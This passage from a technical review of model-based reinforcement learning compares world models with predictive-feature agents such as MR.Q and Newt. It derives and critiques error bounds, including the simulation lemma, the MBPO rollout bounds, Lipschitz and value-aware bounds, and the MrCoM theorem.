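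These six transitions show what every action does to every value of each bit, so only one model remains. It predicts that an agent starting with both bits off can flip one, then the other, and earn 1. But a value function that is 0 everywhere except in the final rewarding state also satisfies the Bellman equation on these transitions, because none of them reaches that state and both sides of the equation are 0 for all six. This value function would be correct if every action switched both bits off. The data rule that out, but an agent that checks only values cannot detect the conflict.

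The advantage comes from the factored dynamics, in which each part of the next state depends on only some parts of the current one. If any state and action could lead to any next state, the data would provide no information about unseen transitions, and the two sets would be equal.

The theorem assumes that both approaches start with the same knowledge and that the true model is in the class. Neural networks guarantee neither.

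### Imagined transitions in small grids

Young and colleagues tested the idea with ordinary networks in mazes of 3 by 3 cells. The training data contained every transition from mazes with one wall, plus varying amounts of data from test mazes with two walls. One agent learned values directly from the data. Two others learned values from a model's one- or ten-step rollouts, which started from recorded states.

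| Data from the test mazes | No model | One-step rollouts | Ten-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| every transition | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| the path to the goal | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| the cell furthest from the goal | fails | fails | succeeds |
| none | fails | fails | fails |

An agent failed if most of its 30 training runs chose a wrong action in any cell. With data from the path alone, the one-step model could predict the results of untried actions there. Only ten-step rollouts could reach the goal when the data came from a single cell. The network had no built-in assumption that walls act locally, but it learned this well enough from the one-wall mazes.

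The researchers then let agents collect their own data in larger mazes, in a grid where the agent must switch on all the buttons, and in PanFlute, where it must activate several pipes in the right order. Every agent got the same number of updates and of real or imagined transitions per update. In the harder mazes and button grids, a simple model beat experience replay, and its advantage was larger when data were scarce. In an open grid with no factored structure to learn, the model did worse than replay as the grid grew.

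The simple model and the value network were separate, so better features cannot explain the gain, and the imagined data must have helped. However, the agent without a model had no predictive losses, so the experiments do not show whether good features could have produced the same gain.

Young and colleagues also chose environments that should favour a model, and occasionally moved the agent to a rewarding state so that it could learn the reward. Without this help, replay beat the model on PanFlute when data were plentiful. Some learned models also beat the true dynamics there, because they predicted partial rewards for partly correct sequences and so guided exploration. A learned model can therefore help through its errors rather than through accurate predictions of unseen situations.

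### MR.Q: prediction without planning

*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, makes the case for features. MR.Q extends TD3, a model-free algorithm that trains a policy and two value networks. It adds an encoder that turns the state and action into a vector $z_{sa}$, from which simple linear maps should predict the next latent state and the reward:

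$$z_{sa}^\top W_p \approx z_{s'}, \qquad z_{sa}^\top W_r \approx r$$

Another output predicts whether the episode ends. Prediction gives the encoder a training signal at every step, even when rewards are rare or the value estimates are still changing. If the next latent state and the reward are nearly linear in $z_{sa}$, the value should be nearly linear in it too, and so easier to learn.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared MR.Q with Newt over five seeds, mostly with 10 million steps of training. MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten MMBench domains with state inputs, and beat it in all five domains tested with image inputs. It stayed ahead in selected runs of up to 50 million steps. It also reached high scores in less computing time because it has no planner.

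The gap was smaller when one agent trained on all 200 tasks. After 2 million steps, MR.Q scored 0.11 and Newt 0.08. MR.Q then led by 5 to 8% for much of training, but the two finished with similar scores.

MR.Q also had the higher average on 28 unseen tasks, both before and after further training. After that training, it was ahead on 17 of the 28. If a fair coin toss decided each task, MR.Q would be ahead on at least 17 about one time in six, so the count adds little to the evidence from the averages.

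### Evidence that prediction improves the features

In a single-task experiment without planning, Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained the model-free algorithm PPO on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, with and without predictive features, at four network sizes. Ordinary PPO gained little or nothing from a larger network, and on HalfCheetah some larger networks did worse than smaller ones. PPO with predictive features did better than ordinary PPO at every size.

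MR.Q did better than plain TD3, which received the raw state and the instruction vector, in three of four domains and about equally well in the fourth. Plain TD3 had larger value errors and many more inactive units in its value networks, which suggests that it used the networks' capacity poorly.

This comparison removes both the encoder and the predictive losses. A version that kept the encoder but trained it only on value errors would show how much prediction contributes.

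One of the supporting measurements is also hard to interpret. On the MuJoCo tasks, 95% of the variation in MR.Q's features lay along 66 directions, compared with 15 for plain TD3. But TD3's features appear to be its raw inputs, which consist mostly of a 512-number instruction vector. With six tasks, there are only six such vectors, which can vary along at most five directions. TD3's low figure may therefore reflect its input rather than a failure to learn.

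### Why beating Newt does not isolate planning

Plain TD3 also matched or beat Newt in all four domains, although it lacks Newt's planner and predictive features. Predictive features therefore cannot explain TD3's strong results, and a lack of them is unlikely to explain Newt's low scores. Something else in Newt's design or training must have lowered its scores, and planning is only one possible cause.

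The training budgets also differ. Hansen and colleagues designed Newt for 100 million steps and hold its planner close to the pretrained policy for the first 12 million. If Obando-Ceron and colleagues left that schedule unchanged, a run of 10 million steps would end before the constraint was lifted. They do not report whether they shortened the schedule, or whether they kept Newt's demonstrations.

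But a small budget can't be the whole explanation. The single-domain results appear to come from agents trained on one domain each. If so, 10 million steps across MuJoCo's six tasks would be about 1.7 million per task, over three times what Newt usually gets. Newt also improved less than MR.Q when the researchers increased the number of updates per step.

Hansen and colleagues obtained the opposite ranking with a different version of TD3. Across all 200 tasks, with 100 million steps, Newt beat FastTD3, which they had adapted to take instructions. They found that FastTD3 needed eight-step value targets to work well in this setting. Whether TD3 beats Newt may therefore depend on the version of TD3, the tuning, the number of tasks and the number of steps.

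*Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) supports the model-based side with EZ-M, a multitask agent for humanoid robots. It reports that EZ-M, with only 16 million parameters, is more sample-efficient than its baselines, which include the model-free multitask agent BRC. As with MR.Q and Newt, the comparison is between complete systems that differ in many ways.

Hansen and Wang, who also co-wrote the Newt paper, published their work on hallucination in June 2026, the same month as the MR.Q comparison. Their work is not a reply to that comparison, which it does not cite. It also does not cite the original MR.Q paper or test a model-free agent alongside the world model.

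### Adding and removing the planner

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test, which added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2, with a separate agent trained on each of 17 tasks. The planner lowered MR.Q's return on 16 tasks. It raised TD-MPC2's return on 11 of 12 Control Suite tasks but lowered it on four of five Gym tasks. The two agents' models were about equally accurate, so model error does not explain why planning usually helped TD-MPC2 but hurt MR.Q.

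Chang and colleagues attribute the harm to overestimated values. The planner chooses the actions that go into the training data, but the value target uses the estimated value of the action the policy would take in the next state. The data may contain few such actions, so errors in their values go uncorrected, and the planner then selects actions that lead to overestimated values.

Their remedy, MRS.Q, trains ten value networks and uses the lowest of the ten estimates in both the value targets and the planner. The table gives average scores over ten seeds after a million steps. Gym scores are relative to TD3, and the others are returns divided by 1,000.

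| Agent | Gym | Control Suite | Humanoid without hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planner | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q beat MR.Q clearly on both sets of humanoid tasks. It was slightly ahead on Gym, where the confidence intervals overlap, and slightly behind on the Control Suite. Planning can therefore improve performance even when the features are already good, at least when the value estimates are cautious. The main results don't include an agent with ten value networks and no planner, so some of the gain may come from the extra networks.

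Chang and colleagues also show that a perfect model is not enough if the search is poor. Suppose only one of ten actions is right at each step, and any mistake rules out any reward. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding the right one over three steps, but only a one in 10 million chance over ten steps. A model may predict an unfamiliar situation correctly and still be useless if the planner never tries the actions that lead there.

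The two positions are closer than the MMBench result suggests. Scott Fujimoto, who led the development of MR.Q, co-wrote both Chang and colleagues' paper and the comparison with Newt. The comparison paper lists combining predictive features with planning as a direction for future work.

### A decisive comparison

A test that separates features from planning needs four versions of one agent:

| | Encoder learns from value errors only | Encoder also learns from prediction |
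|---|---|---|
| **Policy chooses actions** | neither | features only |
| **Planner chooses actions** | planning only | both |

The "planning only" version is possible because a dynamics model can learn to predict the latent state without using its prediction errors to update the encoder. Two more versions could train the policy on imagined rollouts, a use of world models that Young and colleagues studied.

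All versions would need the same network sizes, value networks, demonstrations, instructions, and numbers of environment steps and updates. Each would also need its own tuning, because settings that suit a policy can fail with a planner, as happened with MR.Q. Budgets should range from 10 million to 100 million steps, with computing time reported separately.

Most of the MMBench comparison measures performance on tasks in the training pool, where an agent has less need to predict anything unfamiliar. The tests should also measure how agents perform with new masses, friction and rewards before any further training.

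### What only a model offers

A model that can produce rollouts would have other uses even if features alone gave equal scores. For example, Newt can sometimes carry out a 24-step plan without new observations, whereas MR.Q's policy needs a new observation before every action.

A planner can also switch to a new reward at test time, as Sobal and colleagues' agent did, if it does not rely on a value network trained for the old reward. A policy trained for the old reward would need retraining, unless it had been trained on a range of goals.

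Planning may also help in unfamiliar states. All of Young and colleagues' agents failed in the two-wall mazes when they had no data from those mazes, because every rollout started from a recorded state. The researchers suggest that an agent could instead plan from a new state when it reaches one, but they did not test this.

MR.Q's training already produces the one-step predictor that these uses require. Chang and colleagues used it for planning without changing what it learns to predict, but planning helped only after they changed how the agent estimates value.

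## How one-step prediction error becomes error in return

World models are usually trained to predict single steps, but the return depends on hundreds of them. For a single scenario, the simulation lemma (Kearns and Singh, 2002) bounds how far a model's estimate of the return can be from the true return when each one-step prediction is slightly wrong.

### The simulation lemma, line by line

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and $R$, and the agent knows the reward function. The same policy runs in the real environment and in the model, from the same distribution of starting states.

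The lemma measures prediction error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D_{\text{TV}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s |P(s) - Q(s)|$$

Assume that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one.

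Let $P(s'|s)$ be the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ when the policy picks the action, and let $d_t(s)$ be the probability of being in state $s$ after $t$ steps. A hat marks the model's version. Then

$$d_{t+1}(s') - \hat d_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s d_t(s)\big[P(s'|s) - \hat P(s'|s)\big] + \sum_s \hat P(s'|s)\big[d_t(s) - \hat d_t(s)\big]$$

The first sum is the error that the model adds in this step, and the second is the earlier error carried forward. Now take absolute values, add over all $s'$ and halve the result. The first sum contributes at most $\varepsilon$, because it averages errors that are each at most $\varepsilon$. The second contributes at most the previous distance, because the probabilities $\hat P(s'|s)$ add up to 1. The distance between the two state distributions therefore grows by at most $\varepsilon$ per step. It starts at zero, so after $t$ steps

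$$D_{\text{TV}}(d_t, \hat d_t) \le t\varepsilon$$

The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum of $d_t(s)\,r(s)$ over all states, where $r(s)$ is the policy's average reward in $s$. No reward exceeds $R$, so the real and predicted rewards differ by at most

$$R\sum_s |d_t(s) - \hat d_t(s)| = 2R\,D_{\text{TV}}(d_t, \hat d_t) \le 2Rt\varepsilon$$

Discounting these differences and adding them up gives the bound on the return $J$:

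$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, 2Rt\varepsilon = \frac{2R\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The factor of 2 appears because total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is necessary if rewards can range from $-R$ to $R$, but not if they lie between 0 and $R$. The $\gamma$ in the numerator appears because both runs start from the same states, so the first reward has no error. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter, appears twice because the model can add an error at each of those steps, and each error can affect all the rewards that follow.

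If the model also predicts rewards, with an error of at most $\varepsilon_r$, the bound grows by $\varepsilon_r/(1-\gamma)$. This term has only one horizon factor because a wrong reward does not change where the agent goes next. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accordingly describes reward error as less severe than error in the dynamics.

### A bound of 198 on returns of at most 100

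With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 198. But no return can exceed 100, so two returns differ by at most 100, however bad the model is. The bound is therefore informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $(1-\gamma)/2\gamma$, or about 0.005. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, the threshold is 0.0015.

Such accuracy is hard to guarantee. Maximum likelihood training reduces the KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions, and Pinsker's inequality gives $\varepsilon \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Guaranteeing an $\varepsilon$ of 0.005 this way requires a divergence of at most 0.00005 for every state and action.

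Part of the problem is the derivation. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit $t\varepsilon$ passes 1 after 100 steps, although no total variation distance can be larger than 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, avoid this by tracking the overlap between the two state distributions. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the overlap, so the distance after $t$ steps is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. For rewards between 0 and $R$, this gives

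$$|J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)| \le \frac{R}{1-\gamma} - \frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

In the example, the bound falls from 198 to 49.7. Lobel and Parr show with a two-state example that no smaller bound can hold in general. If a robot earns 1 per step while it stands and never falls, its true return is 100. If the model has it falling with probability 0.01 at each step and unable to get up, the estimated return is 50.3. An error of one percentage point per step can therefore halve the estimated return.

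An agent usually wants to choose a policy, not just evaluate one. In the worst case, the model underestimates the best policy by the full bound and overestimates another policy by the same amount. If the agent picks the policy that looks best in the model, its loss can therefore be up to twice the bound. For $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$:

| $\varepsilon$ | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Limit on the loss from choosing a policy in the model |
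|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 198 | 49.7 | 99.5 |
| 0.005 | 99 | 33.1 | 66.2 |
| 0.001 | 19.8 | 9.0 | 18.0 |

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that a better proof cannot help much, so further progress must come from changing what models learn to predict well.

### When the data come from an older policy

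The lemma requires the model's prediction error to be small for every state and action. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) calls this impractical, because the agent would need data covering all of them. The requirement may also be unnecessary, since a walking robot doesn't need accurate predictions of every way it could fall.

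In practice, researchers can measure the error only on data from some earlier policy $\pi_D$. As the agent improves its policy, it visits other states, where the model may be worse. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, add this shift to the bound. They write $\varepsilon_m$ for the model's average error on the states that $\pi_D$ visits, taking the worst time step, and $\varepsilon_\pi$ for the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action choices in any state. They split the gap into two parts:

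$$J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi) = \big[J(\pi) - J(\pi_D)\big] + \big[J(\pi_D) - \hat J(\pi)\big]$$

The first bracket compares two policies in the real environment, so each step adds at most $\varepsilon_\pi$ to the distance between their state distributions. In the second bracket, both the policy and the dynamics differ, so each step adds at most $\varepsilon_m + \varepsilon_\pi$. The earlier argument then gives

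$$J(\pi) \ge \hat J(\pi) - \frac{2R\gamma(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{4R\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

The last term accounts for the different actions the policies may choose, and so the different rewards they may earn, even in the same state. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy shift of 0.01 adds 400 to the bound even if the model is perfect on the old data.

### Why short rollouts from real states help

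A rollout of five steps can drift by at most $5\varepsilon$, however long the task is. Janner and colleagues therefore start rollouts from states the agent has visited and stop them after $k$ steps. But those states come from the old policy. A longer rollout gives the new policy more time to reach the states it would normally visit, but also lets more model error build up.

If $\varepsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error on the new policy's states, their bound on the resulting gap simplifies to

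$$2R\left[\frac{\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\varepsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

The first term falls as $k$ grows and the second rises. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps lowers the bound only while $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_{m'}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the bound is lowest at 11 steps if $\varepsilon_{m'}$ is 0.09 and at 69 steps if it is 0.05. If $\varepsilon_{m'}$ is above 0.1, the bound is lowest at $k = 0$, where the model isn't used at all.

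The error on the new policy's states is unknown until the agent has data from them. A version of the bound that uses only the old error $\varepsilon_m$ must allow for the worst case on those states, and is always lowest at $k = 0$. To justify using the model, Janner and colleagues measured how quickly its error grew as the policy moved away from $\pi_D$. The error grew more slowly for models trained on more data.

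Even the more favourable version of the bound is far too loose to guarantee anything. In the 11-step example, it falls from 2,000 without the model to 1,989 with it, although returns on that task can't exceed 100. The argument for short rollouts rests mainly on experiments. Janner and colleagues' algorithm, MBPO, trains a policy on short rollouts with soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free method. On Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 environment steps as SAC alone did after 3 million. On Hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning.

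However, short rollouts don't always work. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) ran MBPO with the same settings on 15 Control Suite tasks, and MBPO failed to improve its policy on six. Without the model-generated data, MBPO is just SAC, so the paper attributes the failures to that data.

### Two predictions a millimetre apart

Total variation distance also ignores how far apart two predictions are. Suppose a simulated foot lands at exactly 100 millimetres and the model predicts exactly 101. The two distributions put all their probability on different points, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the same as if the model had predicted a landing a kilometre away. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the standard bound is 19,800.

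Random noise reduces this problem only if there is a lot of it. If both predictions were bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, their distance would be 0.38. Bringing the distance below 0.005 would take a standard deviation of about 80 millimetres. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so the lemma can make a very good model of a simulated robot look as bad as possible.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) uses the Wasserstein distance instead. If each distribution is a pile of sand, this is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. For the two foot positions, it is 1 millimetre.

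A small error in position matters little if the dynamics and rewards treat nearby states similarly. A function is Lipschitz with constant $K$ if its outputs are never more than $K$ times as far apart as its inputs. Take deterministic dynamics $f$ with this property and a model $\hat f$ whose one-step error is at most $\Delta$. If the rollout is off by $e_t$ after $t$ steps, then

$$e_{t+1} = |\hat f(\hat s_t) - f(s_t)| \le |\hat f(\hat s_t) - f(\hat s_t)| + |f(\hat s_t) - f(s_t)| \le \Delta + K e_t$$

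Each step adds a new error of at most $\Delta$ and multiplies the old one by at most $K$, so after $n$ steps

$$e_n \le \Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1})$$

Asadi and colleagues prove the same for random dynamics and a fixed sequence of actions, where $K$ can be the constant of the environment or of the model, whichever is smaller. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses this sum to explain compounding error. If the reward changes by at most $K_R$ per unit of distance, discounting and adding the errors gives

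$$|V(s) - \hat V(s)| \le \frac{\gamma K_R \Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)}$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of the starting state. The sum is finite only if $\gamma K < 1$. The table uses an error of 1 millimetre per step, a reward that changes by 1 per metre, and $\gamma = 0.99$.

| $K$ | Rollout error after 20 steps, at most | After 100 steps, at most | Error in value, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8 mm | 10 mm | 0.91 |
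| 1.0 | 20 mm | 100 mm | 9.9 |
| 1.1 | 57 mm | 138 m | no limit |

### Foot contacts and unstable motion

When $K$ is above 1, the bound on the rollout error grows exponentially with the length of the rollout. Foot contacts can make $K$ very large. Suppose a foot moving down at 1 metre per second reaches the floor just before the end of the time step and stops. If it had started a millimetre higher, it would still be moving when the step ended. A difference of 0.001 metres in starting height becomes a difference of 1 metre per second in final velocity, so $K$ is about 1,000 in these units.

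Using the model's constant instead of the environment's does not avoid the problem. A smooth model has to predict nearly the same speed for both feet, so its prediction for one of them must be off by about 0.5 metres per second or more. A smoother model therefore has a lower $K$ but a higher $\Delta$. Asadi and colleagues saw signs of such a trade-off on CartPole and Pendulum, where models with an intermediate limit on $K$ led to the best policies.

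Contacts also make the dynamics harder to learn. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) varied only the stiffness of the contacts in a simple simulated system. Stiffer contacts made training less reliable, worsened generalisation and increased the amount of data needed.

A model that is smoother than the real physics can still be better for control. In *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*, Moore, Lee and Chen (2026) limited the Lipschitz constant of a network that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. On some tasks, planning with the smooth network succeeded in all five attempts, while planning with a standard network failed in all five. Smaller compounding errors may not be the reason, because their planner follows the model's gradients, which smoothing also improves. But smoothing also helped planners that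 sample actions instead of following gradients.

In walking and running, errors often seem not to shrink again between contacts, which makes large values of $K$ at isolated contacts matter more. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) measured how quickly nearby trajectories separate under trained policies. On the Control Suite's walker and cheetah, they separated exponentially on average for all three algorithms tested, including DreamerV3. In one example, tilting the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start led to clearly different motion after about 50 steps.

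Discounting outweighs this growth only if the growth is slow enough, which for $\gamma = 0.99$ means below about 1% per step. Above that rate, the return can stop being a differentiable function of the policy's parameters, according to *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023). *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) derives a bound on how strongly the return depends on the starting state, and this bound grows exponentially with episode length above the same threshold.

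Worst-case constants can also make harmless dynamics look unstable. For the frictionless cart with steps of 0.1 seconds, measuring distance in raw metres and metres per second gives a $K$ of about 1.05. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\gamma K$ exceeds 1, so the bound puts no finite limit on the error in value. The cart's real errors do not grow exponentially, but the bound allows for exponential growth because it applies the worst one-step stretching at every step.

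*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound to learned rewards and to policies that react to the state. It replaces $K$ with $L_f(1 + L_\pi)$, where $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy, so a more reactive policy always makes the bound larger. In practice, such feedback can correct errors. In Young and Pugeault's tests of pole balancing, two of the three algorithms learned policies that brought nearby trajectories together.

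Timor and colleagues checked their bound on 525 artificial problems that satisfied $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi) < 1$. The bound always held, but it was loose: the median ratio of the bound to the true gap was 29 on one group of problems and 286 on the other. They describe the case where the condition fails as an open question.

### Counting only the errors that change value

Both kinds of bound penalise errors that have no effect on the return. A value-aware bound leaves them out. Write $PV$ for the expected value of the next state under the real dynamics and $\hat P V$ for the same expectation under the model. The value of a state is its reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state, so

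$$V - \hat V = \gamma(P - \hat P)V + \gamma\hat P(V - \hat V)$$

The last term is at most $\gamma$ times the largest gap between $V$ and $\hat V$. Moving it to the left-hand side gives the form that Rakhsha, Kemertas and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Model Correction in Reinforcement Learning*, use:

$$\max_s |V(s) - \hat V(s)| \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \big|(P - \hat P)V(s)\big|$$

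The right-hand side now has only one horizon factor, $1/(1-\gamma)$. If we know only that $V$ lies between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$, a second factor appears and the right-hand side is at most $R\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is the simulation lemma without its factor of 2. If $V$ changes by at most $K_V$ per unit of distance, the last factor is at most $K_V\Delta$, which leads to a Wasserstein bound.

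Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove that total variation distance can overstate or understate how much a model's errors matter. A model can be at distance 1 from the truth and still give the exact value of every policy, for example if it mispredicts only the brightness of a lamp that affects neither movement nor reward. An arbitrarily small error can also reverse the order of two actions whose values are almost equal. They therefore judge a model one decision at a time. An agent should switch from its current policy to a new one only if the predicted improvement exceeds the sum of the possible errors in the two policies' predicted returns. Otherwise, the new policy may still be better, but the agent needs more data to know.

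Value-aware bounds are difficult to use because $V$ is unknown while the model is still learning. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two solutions by Farahmand and colleagues. The first trains the model against the worst case over a set of possible value functions, and the second uses the agent's current estimate of $V$. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the first solution amounts to minimising the Wasserstein distance if the set contains every function with a given Lipschitz constant. With a smaller set, a low Wasserstein distance still guarantees a low value-aware loss, but the two are no longer equivalent.

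Rakhsha and colleagues instead correct the model during planning. They choose a few functions of the state, measure their expected values at the next step in the real environment, and adjust the model's predictions as little as possible to match those values. The remaining error in value depends on how closely a weighted sum of these functions can approximate $V$. If some weighted sum equals $V$, the error disappears, even if the model's other predictions are still wrong.

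These guarantees hold for one value function, and therefore for one reward. Like a value-equivalent model, a model that meets them may fail when the reward changes.

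## Error bounds for a model shared across scenarios

The simulation lemma takes the model's one-step error in a scenario as given. When a model is trained on several scenarios and used in a new one, a useful bound must also limit the one-step error there.

Suppose a model has learned to predict the speed gain from a push for several carts, and the agent meets a new cart of mass $m$. The agent guesses that training cart $\hat m$ is the most similar and uses the model's prediction for it. The most similar one is in fact $m'$. With $g$ for the true gain and $\hat g$ for the predicted one,

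$$|\hat g(\hat m) - g(m)| \le |\hat g(\hat m) - \hat g(m')| + |\hat g(m') - g(m')| + |g(m') - g(m)|$$

The terms on the right are the error in inferring the context, the error in fitting a training scenario, and the distance from the training scenarios to the new one. The number of training scenarios affects the distance. With 11 carts evenly spaced from 1 to 2 kilograms, a new cart in that range is within 0.05 kilograms of one of them, and the last term is below 0.005. With 101 carts, the last term is below 0.0005. But for a 3-kilogram cart, the last term is 0.017 however many training carts lie between 1 and 2 kilograms.

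### MrCoM's theorem

Xiong and colleagues offer a bound for MrCoM, their model for several robots. It limits the difference between a policy's return in scenario $i$ and the return that the learned model predicts. The theorem assumes that a function $f^*$ maps every scenario's observations into one latent space (unified mapping), where the same state and action always have the same consequences (dynamics homogeneity). All scenarios therefore share one latent transition function $\widetilde T$, which equals each scenario's true dynamics $T^i$. The bound then uses three errors:

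- $\epsilon_T$, the total variation distance between $\widetilde T$ and $T^i$
- $\epsilon_S$, the distance between the learned representation $f(o)$ and the correct latent state
- $\epsilon_\pi$, the largest total variation distance between the action choices of the current policy and those of the policy $\pi_D$ that collected the data

The constants $C_T$ and $C_\pi$ describe how sharply the dynamics and the policy respond to a small change in the state. Lemma 3 uses $C_T$ to show that a representation error raises the dynamics error from $\epsilon_T$ to $\epsilon_T + C_T\epsilon_S$. Lemma 4 likewise raises the policy difference from $\epsilon_\pi$ to $\epsilon_\pi + \tfrac12 C_\pi\epsilon_S$. Lemma 5 limits the difference in return when both the policy and the dynamics differ:

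$$|G^1(\pi_1) - G^2(\pi_2)| \le \frac{2R\gamma(\epsilon_\pi + \epsilon_T)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2R\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

To combine the lemmas, Xiong and colleagues split the gap in two, as Janner and colleagues do. The first part, $L_1$, is the difference between the real returns of the current policy and the data-collecting one. The second, $L_2$, is the difference between the data-collecting policy's real return and the current policy's return in the learned model. Putting the enlarged errors from Lemmas 3 and 4 into Lemma 5 gives a limit for each part. Their sum is Theorem 6, which simplifies to

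$$\big|\widetilde G^i(\pi) - \widetilde G_\theta(\pi)\big| \le \frac{R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[4\epsilon_\pi + 2\gamma\epsilon_T + \big((2-\gamma)C_\pi + 2\gamma C_T\big)\epsilon_S\Big]$$

where $\widetilde G^i$ and $\widetilde G_\theta$ are the returns in scenario $i$ and in the learned model. Without representation error, this has the same form as Janner and colleagues' single-scenario bound and is just as loose.

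### Problems in the statement and the proof

The AAAI version and the preprint have the same assumptions, lemmas and theorem. The proofs are in the preprint's appendix, and several of their steps fail as written.

The most serious problem is the definition of $\epsilon_T$. The assumptions make $\widetilde T$ equal to $T^i$, so the distance between them is always zero. The learned model does not appear in the definition, although $L_2$ depends on it. If the representation is perfect and the policy is the one that collected the data, the theorem implies that any learned model, however bad, predicts the return exactly. The natural fix is to define $\epsilon_T$ as the largest distance between the learned model and the true dynamics.

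The policy's sensitivity is also zero as printed:

$$C_\pi = \max_s \nabla_s \sum_a \pi_1(a|s)$$

The action probabilities sum to 1 in every state, so this gradient is zero. The lemma requires the sum of the absolute gradients instead. The formula for $C_T$ has a related error. It sums over actions, but total variation distance requires a sum over next states.

The appendix's bound on $L_1$ omits a term. Even in the real environment, a representation error changes the policy's actions and therefore the states it visits. Lemmas 4 and 5 together give the missing term, $R\gamma C_\pi\epsilon_S/(1-\gamma)^2$. Including it changes the theorem's $(2-\gamma)C_\pi$ to $2C_\pi$.

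Lemma 8, a step in the proof of Lemma 5, assumes that the KL divergence between two transition distributions is at most $\delta$ and concludes that the state distributions are within a total variation distance of $t\delta$ after $t$ steps. Pinsker's inequality gives only $t\sqrt{\delta/2}$. If one model assigns a fall a probability of 0.50 and another 0.51, the divergence is 0.0002 but the total variation distance is 0.01, fifty times the lemma's bound for one step. The mistake can be fixed because the errors in the theorem are already total variation distances. Using that distance throughout the proof gives Lemma 5 without any KL divergence.

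Lemmas 3 and 4 use first-order approximations of the dynamics and the policy, so they hold only approximately, when representation errors are small and the dynamics are smooth. In MuJoCo's deterministic physics, a tiny change in the state usually makes the total variation distance 1, so $C_T$ has no finite value. Lemma 3 therefore does not apply to the simulator in which Xiong and colleagues tested MrCoM, unless the dynamics include enough noise.

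A single observation does not reveal a cart's mass, so the unified mapping must differ between scenarios or use past observations, as MrCoM's network does. The error in inferring the mass then becomes part of $\epsilon_S$.

### What the theorem still shows

With these corrections, and for sufficiently smooth dynamics and policies, the bound becomes

$$\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[2\epsilon_\pi + \gamma\epsilon_T + (C_\pi + \gamma C_T)\epsilon_S\Big]$$

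Errors in the representation and the dynamics add rather than multiply. A representation error enters twice, because it worsens the prediction and changes the action the policy chooses. If the prediction or the action changes sharply with the latent state, a small representation error can matter more than a moderate dynamics error.

All these errors must be small in the target scenario. The theorem gives a bound for a single scenario in a shared latent space, and does not derive the errors from performance on the training scenarios. It has no term for the number of training scenarios or their distance from an unseen one, so for the same errors it gives the same bound after training on three robots as on 3,000.

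The theorem also does not show that MrCoM's losses reduce the errors. Xiong and colleagues write that meta-value regularisation reduces the policy error $\epsilon_\pi$, but this error measures how much the current policy differs from the one that collected the data. The meta-value term trains the world model and does not keep those two policies close.

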